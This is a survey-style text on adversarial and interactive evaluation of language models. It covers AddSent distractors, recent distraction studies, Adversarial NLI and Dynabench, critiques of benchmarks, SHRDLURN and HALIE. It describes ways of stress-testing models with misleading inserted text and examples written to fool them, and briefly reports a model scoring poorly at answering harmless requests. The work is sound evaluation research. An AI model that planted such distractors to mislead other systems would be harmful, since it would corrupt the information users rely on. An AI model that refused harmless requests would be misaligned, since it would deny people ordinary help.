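Image classifiers and reading systems fail in nearly opposite ways. Jia and Liang call image classifiers oversensitive because they give different labels to two pictures that mean the same thing, and reading systems overstable because they treat two sentences with different meanings as the same. In their example, the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the added sentence says that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. The person and year are wrong, but the sentence shares enough words with the question to mislead a system that matches words.

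This difference affects how developers can fix the problem. Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when the input changes slightly. A reading system has to keep its answer when someone rewords a sentence, but also detect when someone changes a name or a date. Training it to ignore every small difference in wording would probably make it more overstable.

AddSent tests only half of this. Jia and Liang considered paraphrasing the text, the closest equivalent to altering an image, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and programs could not paraphrase reliably enough. Their results therefore do not show whether the sixteen systems would have kept their answers if the same questions had been reworded.

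### Training on the distractors

As a remedy, Jia and Liang also tried training the single BiDAF model from scratch on the usual questions plus examples with a distracting sentence added. Having crowd workers correct a sentence for every training example would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected output of AddSent's first three steps.

| F1 of the single BiDAF model | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
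| --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent with a moved sentence and new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

In the first two rows, the model recovered most of its accuracy and lost less than a point on the original questions. Almost all the improvement disappeared when the researchers moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and used a new set of fake answers, with Charles Babbage replacing Jeff Dean. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

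This resembles what happened to the image defenses of 2018, which held up against the attacks their developers had tried but failed against new ones. Adversarial training for images is less exposed to the problem because it generates new alterations at every step, which was too slow for text in 2017. AddSent also follows a single procedure. People can invent more varied adversarial examples, and later projects such as Adversarial NLI and Dynabench asked them to.

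### Distraction in small open models

Language models now often receive a question along with search results, earlier messages and the output of other programs. Much of this material can be irrelevant, so distraction has become a problem in ordinary use as well as in deliberate attacks.

Even an unrelated, harmless sentence can affect a small model's predictions. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. In its running example, a model completes the phrase "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" before the phrase lowers the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1. Models exponentiate these scores to compute probabilities, so if nothing else changed, the odds of "Berlin" would fall to about a third of their former value. The added sentence suggests no other city and shares no topic with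 the phrase, so AddSent's explanation, that a system confuses similar statements, cannot account for this effect.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads attended to it and contributed less support from the question for the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction on four tasks. It also preserved most of the benefit when the added text contained the answer.

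In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to eleven existing test sets, including mathematics, questions about supplied documents and customer service tasks. The added text was a random document, a random conversation or a distractor that another language model had written to resemble the question. They report that the model-written distractors cut average scores by 80.6% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and by 38.3% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

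These percentages overstate the typical loss. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which takes the reciprocal of each score before averaging, so one score near zero can dominate the result. The small model scored 0.8 on one of the customer service tasks, and that single score accounts for most of its fall. An ordinary average of their eleven scores gives smaller losses:

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Written distractor |
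| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, 8 billion parameters | 48.5 | 36.2 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 57.0 |

By this measure, the small model lost 45% of its score when given the written distractors, and Gemini lost 29%. With a random document, they lost 25% and 8%. The larger model was much better at ignoring unrelated text, but a distractor written for the question still lowered its score considerably.

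### Distraction in stronger models

Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses varied greatly from task to task. Written distractors lowered its score only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a mathematics competition, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that required combining facts from several documents. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can safely ignore the extra text. In the document test, the model has to choose which passages to trust, and AddSent made the reading systems of 2017 fail at the same step.

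Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help a model. Jia and Liang had also worried that an added sentence might mislead people as well as models, so they gave their altered paragraphs to human readers. Without a similar comparison, it is hard to know how much of Gemini's fall from 84.0 to 33.0 a careful person would have avoided.

The same study found that letting models use search and a calculator raised their scores on the clean tasks, but when distractors were present, these models scored below those without tools. If a distractor influences a model's search query, the search is likely to return more misleading text.

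Newer commercial models have lost less accuracy in mathematics, even when the added text was deliberately wrong. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write misleading hints, which typically begin with a correct step and then introduce a false one. Across seven sets of mathematics problems, the hints lowered the average score of Gemini 3 Flash from 78.4% to 73.2% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 39.6% to 35.7%. GPT-5.1's score is surprisingly low even without hints, so the Gemini result is probably the better guide to strong models. Gemini lost more on the harder problems, including almost 13 points on a set of olympiad questions. The small model wrote one hint per problem and did not adapt it to either commercial model. As with the image attacks, hints adapted to the target model might lower scores further.

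In multiple-choice tests, wrong answer options can act as distractors. Guo, Yan and colleagues (*CLEAR*, 2026) gave medical questions to 17 models and increased the number of wrong options from one to three. Accuracy fell with each added option, though generally less in larger models. On one exam, adding a second wrong option lowered accuracy by 14% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 7% for the largest. Part of this drop occurs because the chance of guessing correctly falls from one in two to one in three.

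GPT-5.2 scored over 90% on the exam when there was one wrong option, but it did worse with a different change. In a set of real clinical cases, Guo and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above". With three wrong options beside it, GPT-5.2 picked it only about half the time and otherwise chose a wrong answer. A model that can find the correct answer among several options may still choose a wrong one when the correct answer is not listed.

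The newest commercial models in these studies date from late 2025. The studies suggest that strong models can mostly ignore text unrelated to the question. Plausible but false material still misleads them, though how much depends heavily on the task.

### Newer attempts to train against distraction

Training data can make a model easier to distract. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model with 80 billion parameters, says the model came to rely too much on supplied documents after training on long documents paired with questions that the documents always answered. When factual questions came with documents that did not contain the answer, the model scored 30–40% lower than on the same questions without documents. After the developers trained it on examples with irrelevant material mixed in, the loss was 10%.

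The form of training also matters. When Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate worked examples that contained distractors, its average under written distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding the model for correct final answers instead raised the average to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. These averages are harmonic means, so they can be compared with one another but not with the ordinary averages in the table above.

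Language models can also write new distractors throughout training, which was impractical for Jia and Liang. In *Seirênes*, Zhang and colleagues trained a single model both to write misleading hints and to solve problems despite them. The model was rewarded for writing hints that made its own answers worse. They compared this with training on a fixed set of hints that the model had written beforehand, and counted the training steps at which hints lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. With fixed hints, the share of such steps fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second, as the model learned to get past them. With new hints, it rose slightly, from 18.4% to 20.4%.

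The researchers then tested the 4-billion-parameter model on distractors that Gemini 3 Flash had written from different instructions. Training reduced the damage from 9.4 to 4.9 on a broad multiple-choice test, but only from 19.0 to 16.2 on elementary science questions. On school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, the damage was small before training, and training did not reduce it.

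## Adversarial NLI and Dynabench: people write examples to defeat the model

People can change their approach when a trick stops working, whereas AddSent uses a single procedure that a model can learn to handle. In Adversarial NLI and its successor, Dynabench, people wrote examples while watching a model's answers, and researchers then retrained the model on those examples.

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). By 2019 the best models got about 90% of the answers right on the two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. But crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and their habits made the answers easier to guess from the hypothesis alone. Contradictions, for example, often contained "not" or "never". In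 *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a model on the hypotheses alone, and it still got 72% on SNLI and 62% on MNLI. Random guessing would get about 33%.

### The collection loop

Nie and colleagues wanted a dataset with fewer of these cues, and one that would stay difficult for longer. They collected it in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A crowd worker receives a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction".
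2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label, and sees how much probability the target model gives to each of the three labels.
3. If the model answers correctly, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it errs, the worker explains what probably misled it.
4. Two other people check the label of each example that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The writer earns a bonus if they confirm it.
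5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data, including the attempts that failed to fool the old one, and start the next round.

The test sets contain only confirmed model errors. In one example, the passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral". The writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain.

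### Three rounds

The first target was BERT, a language model from 2018. The later targets were groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
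| Share of examples that were confirmed errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Target's accuracy on the test set | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

BERT scored zero because the test set contains only examples it got wrong. The RoBERTa scores are above zero because each attempt was tested against only one model, picked at random from the group, and the others did not always make the same mistake.

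The models became harder to fool. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the third. The share of confirmed errors rose slightly in the third round, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%. The writers also changed tactics. In the 500 examples that Nie and colleagues analyzed from each round, the share that relied on numbers, such as dates and ages, fell by more than half between the first round and the third.

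Some cues remained in the dataset. RoBERTa trained on all the data but without the passages scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3. Including the passages added less than 3 points, which is within the margin of error for a test of this size. Nie and colleagues conclude that the examples were too hard for the models of the time. That is plausible, but it also means that we can learn very little from the scores in those two rounds about how well RoBERTa used the passage.

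### Dynabench

In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a public website for running this loop. Visitors could pick a task, write an example and see at once whether the model got it wrong. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues that how easily people can fool a system is a better sign of its quality than its score on a fixed test.

The first four tasks in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) were inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The inference task continued Adversarial NLI with a fourth round, this time against two models with different designs. For sentiment, workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they started from nothing. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts, who wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds. About 44% of these fooled the model.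 After the last round, the retrained model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

The method is expensive. An example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Language models can reduce the cost by suggesting questions. In the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) reported that workers who received suggestions spent about a fifth less time per question than workers in ordinary collection. About 6% of their questions fooled the model, compared with 0.6% of ordinary ones.

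MLCommons, an industry association known for its hardware benchmarks, later took over the platform. By 2023, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, Dynabench was hosting leaderboards for contests about training data, including one on which datasets to buy. These contests were quite different from its original purpose. An undated list of goals in MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* includes supporting the existing tasks, adding three new ones a year and finding a sustainable way to fund the research.

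### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree with Dynabench's founders that the standard language benchmarks no longer work. They propose four criteria for better ones:

- **Validity.** A model that scores better should really be better at the task, across the full range of language that the task involves.
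- **Reliable labels.** The test should contain no careless mistakes, and it should either drop ambiguous examples or score them in a way that allows for disagreement.
- **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough to detect differences that matter. A few thousand examples can distinguish 80% from 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.
- **No reward for harmful bias.** A model with social biases should not outscore an otherwise equal model without them.

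Their main objection to adversarial collection concerns validity. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A valid benchmark covers all the skills that a task requires.
2. An adversarial test set keeps an example only if the target model gets it wrong.
3. It therefore tends to leave out the skills that the target has already mastered.
4. A new model can lack some of those skills and still score well.

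Researchers could therefore top the leaderboard with models that are "different without being better". They could do this on purpose, for instance by avoiding the target model's training data so that their own model makes different mistakes.

The second step is true of Adversarial NLI's test sets by design. The third step matters less if someone also runs an ordinary test, which would reveal the missing skills. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve the ordinary tests, but they estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

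### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose three models each label the same 10,000 sentence pairs. Models A and B both get 90% right, and half of B's 1,000 errors are pairs that A also gets wrong. Model C gets 85% right, and its errors are unrelated to those of A and B. A researcher builds one test from the pairs A got wrong and another from the pairs B got wrong.

| | All 10,000 pairs | A's errors only | B's errors only |
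| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Model C | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A and B are equally accurate, but whichever one the researcher picks as the target loses by 50 points. C is the worst of the three and wins both tests. In general, model B's score on A's errors is

1 − P(A and B both wrong) / P(A wrong)

Here that is 1 − 0.05/0.10, or 50%. The formula depends on how much the two models' errors overlap, so B can score higher by making fewer errors or different ones.

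Something similar happened in Adversarial NLI. These are the scores of three models that had all trained on the same data, including all three rounds:

| | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

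RoBERTa beat BERT by 5 points on MNLI and by 16 points on examples written against BERT. On examples written against RoBERTa, its lead over BERT was less than a point, and XLNet overtook RoBERTa.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this on a larger scale, mostly with an automatic filter instead of human writers. The filter removes examples that simple classifiers can solve using a target model's internal representations. They ran it with 18 target models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of target. Part of that may be chance, since the scores were close enough for a few examples to change the order.

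The filtered sets also contained an unusually large share of examples on which human annotators disagreed. This is a problem for the second criterion, because such a test partly measures which of the disputed labels a model predicts. Adversarial NLI's verification step should reduce the problem, though two or three votes cannot rule it out.

### What a low score means

Bowman (2021) also argues, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, that a low absolute score on an adversarial test does not show that a model lacks the ability being tested. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made only of its mistakes, whether it errs on half of all inputs or one in a million, and models that closely resemble it will also score badly. The same procedure could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero, because people sometimes disagree with the majority label for good reasons.

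Bowman found several papers that cited Adversarial NLI without mentioning how its examples were chosen. One used the dataset to claim that language models ignore negation. Kiela and colleagues themselves cite the near-random score of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as evidence that machines were far from human performance. The examples were not written to defeat GPT-3, so the test's design did not guarantee its low score. But the score still depends on both GPT-3's ability and its resemblance to BERT and RoBERTa, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

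Citing old results causes a similar problem. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences reduced the best SQuAD system they tested to an F1 of 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same test, but researchers kept citing the original result as evidence of a weakness in current systems. Bowman worries that this damages researchers' credibility. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to listen to critics who say the system understands nothing, even when they are right that it does harm.

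### The defenders' reply

Kiela and colleagues concede that writers may produce unnatural sentences and that a test built against current models may be unfair to future ones. They recommend using several models as targets, and testing new models on every round as well as on good ordinary test sets. Such broad testing largely answers the worry about missing skills, provided that researchers report all the scores. They also argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems in critical roles.

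Their strongest point may be that Dynabench produces two different numbers. One is a model's accuracy on stored errors, which Bowman criticizes. The other is the share of attempts that fool a model while people are writing, which fell from 18.3% to 8.1% in Adversarial NLI. This share isn't fixed at zero or any other value by how the examples are collected, and it can be compared across models if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. Bowman and Dahl accept a version of this measure, suggesting occasional competitions that test how hard it is to find errors in each of several systems, alongside ordinary tests.

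Kiela and colleagues also expect people to keep exploiting a model's biases until retraining removes them, but this is not guaranteed. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proved that progress can stall after only three rounds in a simple mathematical model of the loop. A more complicated design guarantees more progress.

### Does the training data help elsewhere?

Nie and colleagues tested whether training on adversarial examples also improves a model's results on other tests. When they replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with the same amount of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa's accuracy on those two datasets changed by at most half a percentage point. On tests of particular weaknesses, adding the new data raised accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% for numerical reasoning but made almost no difference for negation.

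Results for question answering are mixed. In *Beat the AI* (2020), BERT and RoBERTa models trained on questions that people wrote to fool a weaker model scored only 2 to 3 F1 points lower on ordinary questions than the same models trained on ordinary data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on varied tests from other sources.

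The number of rounds may explain part of the disagreement. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected inference examples on ten passages over 20 rounds. Three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 hypotheses, the first without a model, the second against a model that never changed, and the third against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 examples that researchers wrote without trying to fool any model.

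Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The third group's sentences were also more varied and contained fewer giveaway cues. This is the best evidence that adversarial data can help on an ordinary test. But the training and test examples used the same ten passages, so the study does not show whether the advantage carries over to new text.

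### Recent models on Adversarial NLI

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, reported how newer models do on the old test sets. The scores for Adversarial NLI are averages over the three rounds:

| Model | MNLI | Adversarial NLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
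| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

Grok was the only model that reasoned before answering, and it answered only 400 examples per task. The comparison leaves out the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. Nie and colleagues succeeded in making a test that lasts, since models that answer directly are still far from solving the dataset seven years after its release.

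The remaining errors are harder to interpret. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested the models on 148 new pairs, each starting from a sentence in recent Wikipedia text. Two language models from outside the comparison wrote the hypotheses, with instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Every model tested got between 93% and 98% right, including DeepSeek, which scored only 58% on Adversarial NLI. The new pairs are easier, partly because the researchers kept only those with undisputed labels. But the result supports Bowman's warning, since anyone who saw only DeepSeek's 58% would badly underestimate its ability to draw a clear inference.

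Another experiment supports the defenders of adversarial collection. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the passages and hypotheses, which makes many examples impossible for a person to judge. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over random guessing on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. High scores therefore depend much more on surface cues in MNLI than in Adversarial NLI, and adversarial collection was supposed to fix that dependence.

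### Items that a model passes half the time

An ordinary test can be too easy to separate good models, and an adversarial one can be too hard. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method between the two, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for items that a model passes about half the time when it answers them repeatedly with some randomness.

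The method uses the Rasch model, a standard tool for designing exams. It gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and assumes that

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a model's ability θ equals an item's difficulty, its probability p of passing is 50%. The information one answer gives about θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.0475 at p = 95%. It therefore takes about five items at p = 95% to learn as much about θ as from one item at p = 50%.

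Wang and colleagues ran nine open models 40 times on each candidate item. They kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimated their difficulties. A new model then receives items matched to its estimated ability. If it is stronger or weaker than all nine, a search program writes new items for it by adding complications, such as a length limit or a role to play, to simple requests. The nine original models also answer the new items, which places those items on the same scale as the old ones.

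The researchers built separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and keeping to a correct answer when a user objects. They then tested five additional open models. In 7 of the 20 model-scale combinations, the new model scored outside the range of the original nine. For example, Falcon-H1R-7B was far better than all nine at refusing harmful requests but worse than all of them at answering harmless ones.

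A shared scale avoids the zero that Bowman objects to, because a model's score depends on the difficulty of its items as well as the share it passes. But the Rasch model assumes that the same items are hard for all models. Models A and B in the invented example violate that assumption, since they have the same overall ability but fail on different pairs. Real models seem to violate it too. On the items that the search program found for the nine original models, the predicted and actual pass rates typically differed by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and the scale. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 8 points.

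## A block game and five writing and question tasks with people taking part

People wrote the examples in Adversarial NLI and Dynabench in response to a model's answers, but the examples were stored, so anyone could run them on a later model. Two other studies scored a system while a person was using it for a task. In 2016, researchers tested how quickly a program could learn its player's language in a block-moving game called SHRDLURN. In 2022, a larger study had people chat, answer questions, solve crosswords, correct summaries and write metaphors with four language models.

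### How the program learns a player's language

Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, designed SHRDLURN for one person and one computer. Each task works as follows:

1. The screen shows a row of stacks of colored blocks. Only the player sees the goal, a different arrangement of the blocks.
2. The player types a phrase in any language.
3. The program lists possible results, with the most probable first.
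4. The player scrolls to the intended result and selects it. The blocks move, and the program learns from the choice.
5. The player continues until the blocks match the goal.

The program can only add a block to a stack or remove the top one. It selects stacks by the color of their top block, by whether they are leftmost or rightmost, or by exclusion. The player never sees these commands. For a typed phrase x and a possible command z, the program computes

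p(z | x) ∝ exp( θ · φ(x, z) )

Here φ records which words in the phrase occur with which parts of the command, and θ holds a weight for each pair. The program then rescales the values so they add up to 1. All the weights start at zero, so the first guesses are arbitrary. When a player types "remove red" and picks a result, the program raises the weights that make this result more probable.

The player picks a result, not a command, and several commands can lead to the same result. If the only red stack is also the leftmost one, "remove red" could mean removing the red stack or removing the leftmost stack. The program adds up the probabilities of all the commands that produce the chosen result, and only later choices can distinguish between them.

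This version learned more slowly than the researchers had hoped. After one example of "remove red", it would take "remove cyan" as another request to remove red blocks, because it had linked the word "remove" with the color red. Wang and colleagues therefore made the program assume that players are cooperative. A player who wanted to remove red blocks would probably have typed "remove red" again. Their example shows the effect:

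| | Remove red | Remove cyan | Other commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability after "remove red" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability after "remove cyan" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a player who wants this types "remove cyan" | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Revised probability after "remove cyan" | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The third row is the second row divided by the sum of the first two, so 0.60 / 1.40 gives 0.43. The last row is the third rescaled to add up to 1. The option of removing red falls from first place to last, but the program cannot yet distinguish cyan from the other possibilities.

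### Scrolling as a measure of success

Wang and colleagues paid 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, $3 each to complete 50 tasks. The players typed 10,223 phrases in total, and the program started from scratch with each player.

All 100 players finished the game, but they could do so without communicating well. The result they needed was always among the first 125 in the list, so a patient player could find it without teaching the program anything. The researchers therefore measured communication by counting scrolls, which is the list position of the result the player chose. A low number means that the program's best guesses were close to what the player meant.

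| Player | Typical phrases | Average scrolls per phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among the best 20 | "Remove the red block" | 2.72 |
| Among the best 20 | "rem cy pos 1" | 3.01 |
| Average | "add 2 red" | 8.37 |
| Among the least successful | "orangeonorangerightmost" | 14.15 |
| Not trying to teach a language | "how are you" | 21.7 |

Twenty-two players typed single letters or random words and mostly scrolled. They averaged 21.6 scrolls per phrase, compared with 7.4 for everyone else.

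The number of scrolls measures how well the player and the program do together. Three players left out the spaces between words. A person could probably have handled this, but the program splits phrases at spaces, so it treated each string as a single new word. Players who described the arrangement they wanted, such as "red orange red", also did badly because the program was designed to take instructions.

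Many players adapted their wording during the game, for example from "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". One player used "the" in each of the first 20 phrases and in none of the last 75. Others stopped alternating between "remove" and "discard". Five players invented their own languages, and one played in Polish.

### Why the test cannot exist in advance

The researchers could prepare the 50 block tasks beforehand, but not the phrases players typed, which depended on how the program had handled earlier phrases. The program's guesses depended in turn on what the player had taught it, so the same phrase could fail at the start of a game and succeed half an hour later.

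Wang and colleagues compared versions of the program by running each one through every recorded game in order. They counted how often its first guess, made before it learned from the player's choice, matched that choice.

| Version | Best 10 players | All 100 players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorizes whole phrases | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| Learns from words and parts of commands | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Also assumes a cooperative player | 52.8% | 33.8% |

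The assumption of cooperation raised accuracy by 4 points for the best players and by almost nothing overall. It lowered accuracy for some of the less consistent players.

A replay like this is another fixed test set, because the recorded players cannot adapt to the version under test. Someone who had played with the memorizing version might have learned to repeat whole phrases exactly, which would have raised that version's accuracy.

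### What cooperation makes easier

In his 2017 talk, Liang used this work to argue that "much more can be learned under a cooperative setting". A held-out test of English would include "remove", "delete", "discard" and "take away", and a system would have to learn them all. A cooperative player needs only one of them, and can keep using it once it works. The player can also teach the colors before harder phrases, and SHRDLURN's levels encouraged this by starting with simple commands. Lidor and Wang (2016) likewise write in *Interactive Language Learning* that the task becomes easier because the person is learning too.

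Consistent players did better in the game. This supports the argument but does not prove it, because no comparison group had to play without adapting. In *Do We Need Natural Language?*, Mu and Sarkar (2019) ran a related experiment with 16 new players. Half could type anything, and the other half could use only 11 words that matched the program's commands. The restricted group averaged 7.6 scrolls per phrase and the free group 12.9. This difference was not statistically significant, because there were few players and their results varied widely, from 4.1 to 28.9 within the free group. The restricted players did report significantly less effort, though.

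Lidor and Wang describe a follow-up in which people adapted less. Twenty workers gave instructions to a calendar program, such as changing a golf lesson to 5 p.m., and they kept to ordinary English without developing a shorthand. If the right result was not near the top of the program's list, the worker could make the change by hand, and the program learned from that. The program pooled what it learned from all the workers, and its first guess was right about 60% of the time. Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) went further in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* by letting users define new phrases using the system's existing commands.

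Most later language models do not learn from their users in this way. In their survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that an ordinary conversation does not change a model's parameters. The user does most of the adapting, by rewording requests until one works.

### Eight kinds of measurement

In December 2022, Lee, Srivastava, Liang and 15 colleagues published *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, which introduced a framework for scoring such conversations called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation). They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo, all now obsolete. Davinci was the original GPT-3, TextDavinci was trained to follow instructions, and TextBabbage was a much smaller model with the same kind of training.

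The researchers collected 1,015 interaction traces. A trace records each state of the screen and each action the user took, such as typing or clicking a button.

| Task | What participants did | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social dialogue | Chatted about an everyday situation | 189 |
| Question answering | Took a multiple-choice quiz, with a model's help on half the questions | 342 |
| Crosswords | Worked on a puzzle for 30 minutes and could consult a model | 350 |
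| Summarization | Corrected a model's summaries of ten documents | 39 |
| Metaphors | Wrote metaphorical sentences from a model's suggestions | 32 |

HALIE extends ordinary scoring in three ways:

- **Process as well as output.** The finished summary is an output. How much the user had to change to get there is part of the process.
- **The user's view as well as a third party's.** Someone who has worked with a model for half an hour may judge it differently from someone who only reads the result.
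- **Preference as well as quality.** A user may enjoy a model that makes more mistakes, or want to use it again.

Combining the three gives eight kinds of measurement. An ordinary benchmark uses only one of them, a third party's assessment of the quality of the output.

### Where the order of the models changed

For the quiz, the researchers took six MMLU questions from each of five subjects, and each participant answered a random ten of these 30. Overall, TextDavinci's users got 69% of questions right, compared with 54% for Jumbo's, 52% for TextBabbage's and 48% for Davinci's. But in some subjects, the models ranked differently alone than with users. TextBabbage alone was the least accurate model on nutrition, yet its users tied for the best score. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate model alone and Jumbo the least, but Jumbo's users scored higher than Davinci's.

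Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals were in the minority, but suggest that a model may be useful for finding relevant facts even when it cannot pick the right answer. Each reversal rests on only six questions, so a different six might have given another order.

In summarization and crosswords, the order also depended on what the researchers measured:

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
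| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries that outside judges found consistent with the document | 65% | 89% | 57% | 56% |
| Average edit distance to the user's corrected summary, in words | 12.4 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Helpfulness for summaries, rated by users (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Crossword letters correct | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Helpfulness for crosswords, rated by users (out of 5) | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

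Outside judges rated TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent by a wide margin, but users edited them the most. TextBabbage copied long passages, which rarely introduces errors. The users also rated its summaries the most consistent, so they apparently wanted more from a summary than consistency.

In crosswords, TextBabbage's users filled in the fewest correct letters but rated it second for helpfulness, probably because it gave wrong answers in fluent, confident sentences. One user got the answer that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. On one of the five puzzles, even TextDavinci's users did significantly worse than others while rating it more helpful. Neither user ratings nor accuracy scores alone would have shown this mismatch.

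The chat task shows why users might like a model that scores lower on most measures. TextDavinci got the best ratings for making sense and sounding human, but users were just as willing to keep talking to Davinci, possibly because its replies were more specific to what they had said. When Lee and colleagues entered "I have a cat" and generated five replies from each model, all five of TextDavinci's replies asked for the cat's name.

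### What it costs to test with people

Testing four models on five crossword puzzles cost $3,500 in participant payments, at $10 for each of 350 people. The metaphor task had only 32 participants, and the models did not differ significantly in how satisfied users were or how outside judges rated the sentences.

People also learn during a test. Quiz participants gradually asked fewer direct questions and more often included the answer options. Some Davinci users found that typing the start of a sentence for the model to complete, such as "cancer is caused by", worked better. A short session therefore underestimates what a practiced user could achieve. It can also overestimate a model's value if people try harder because the tool is new.

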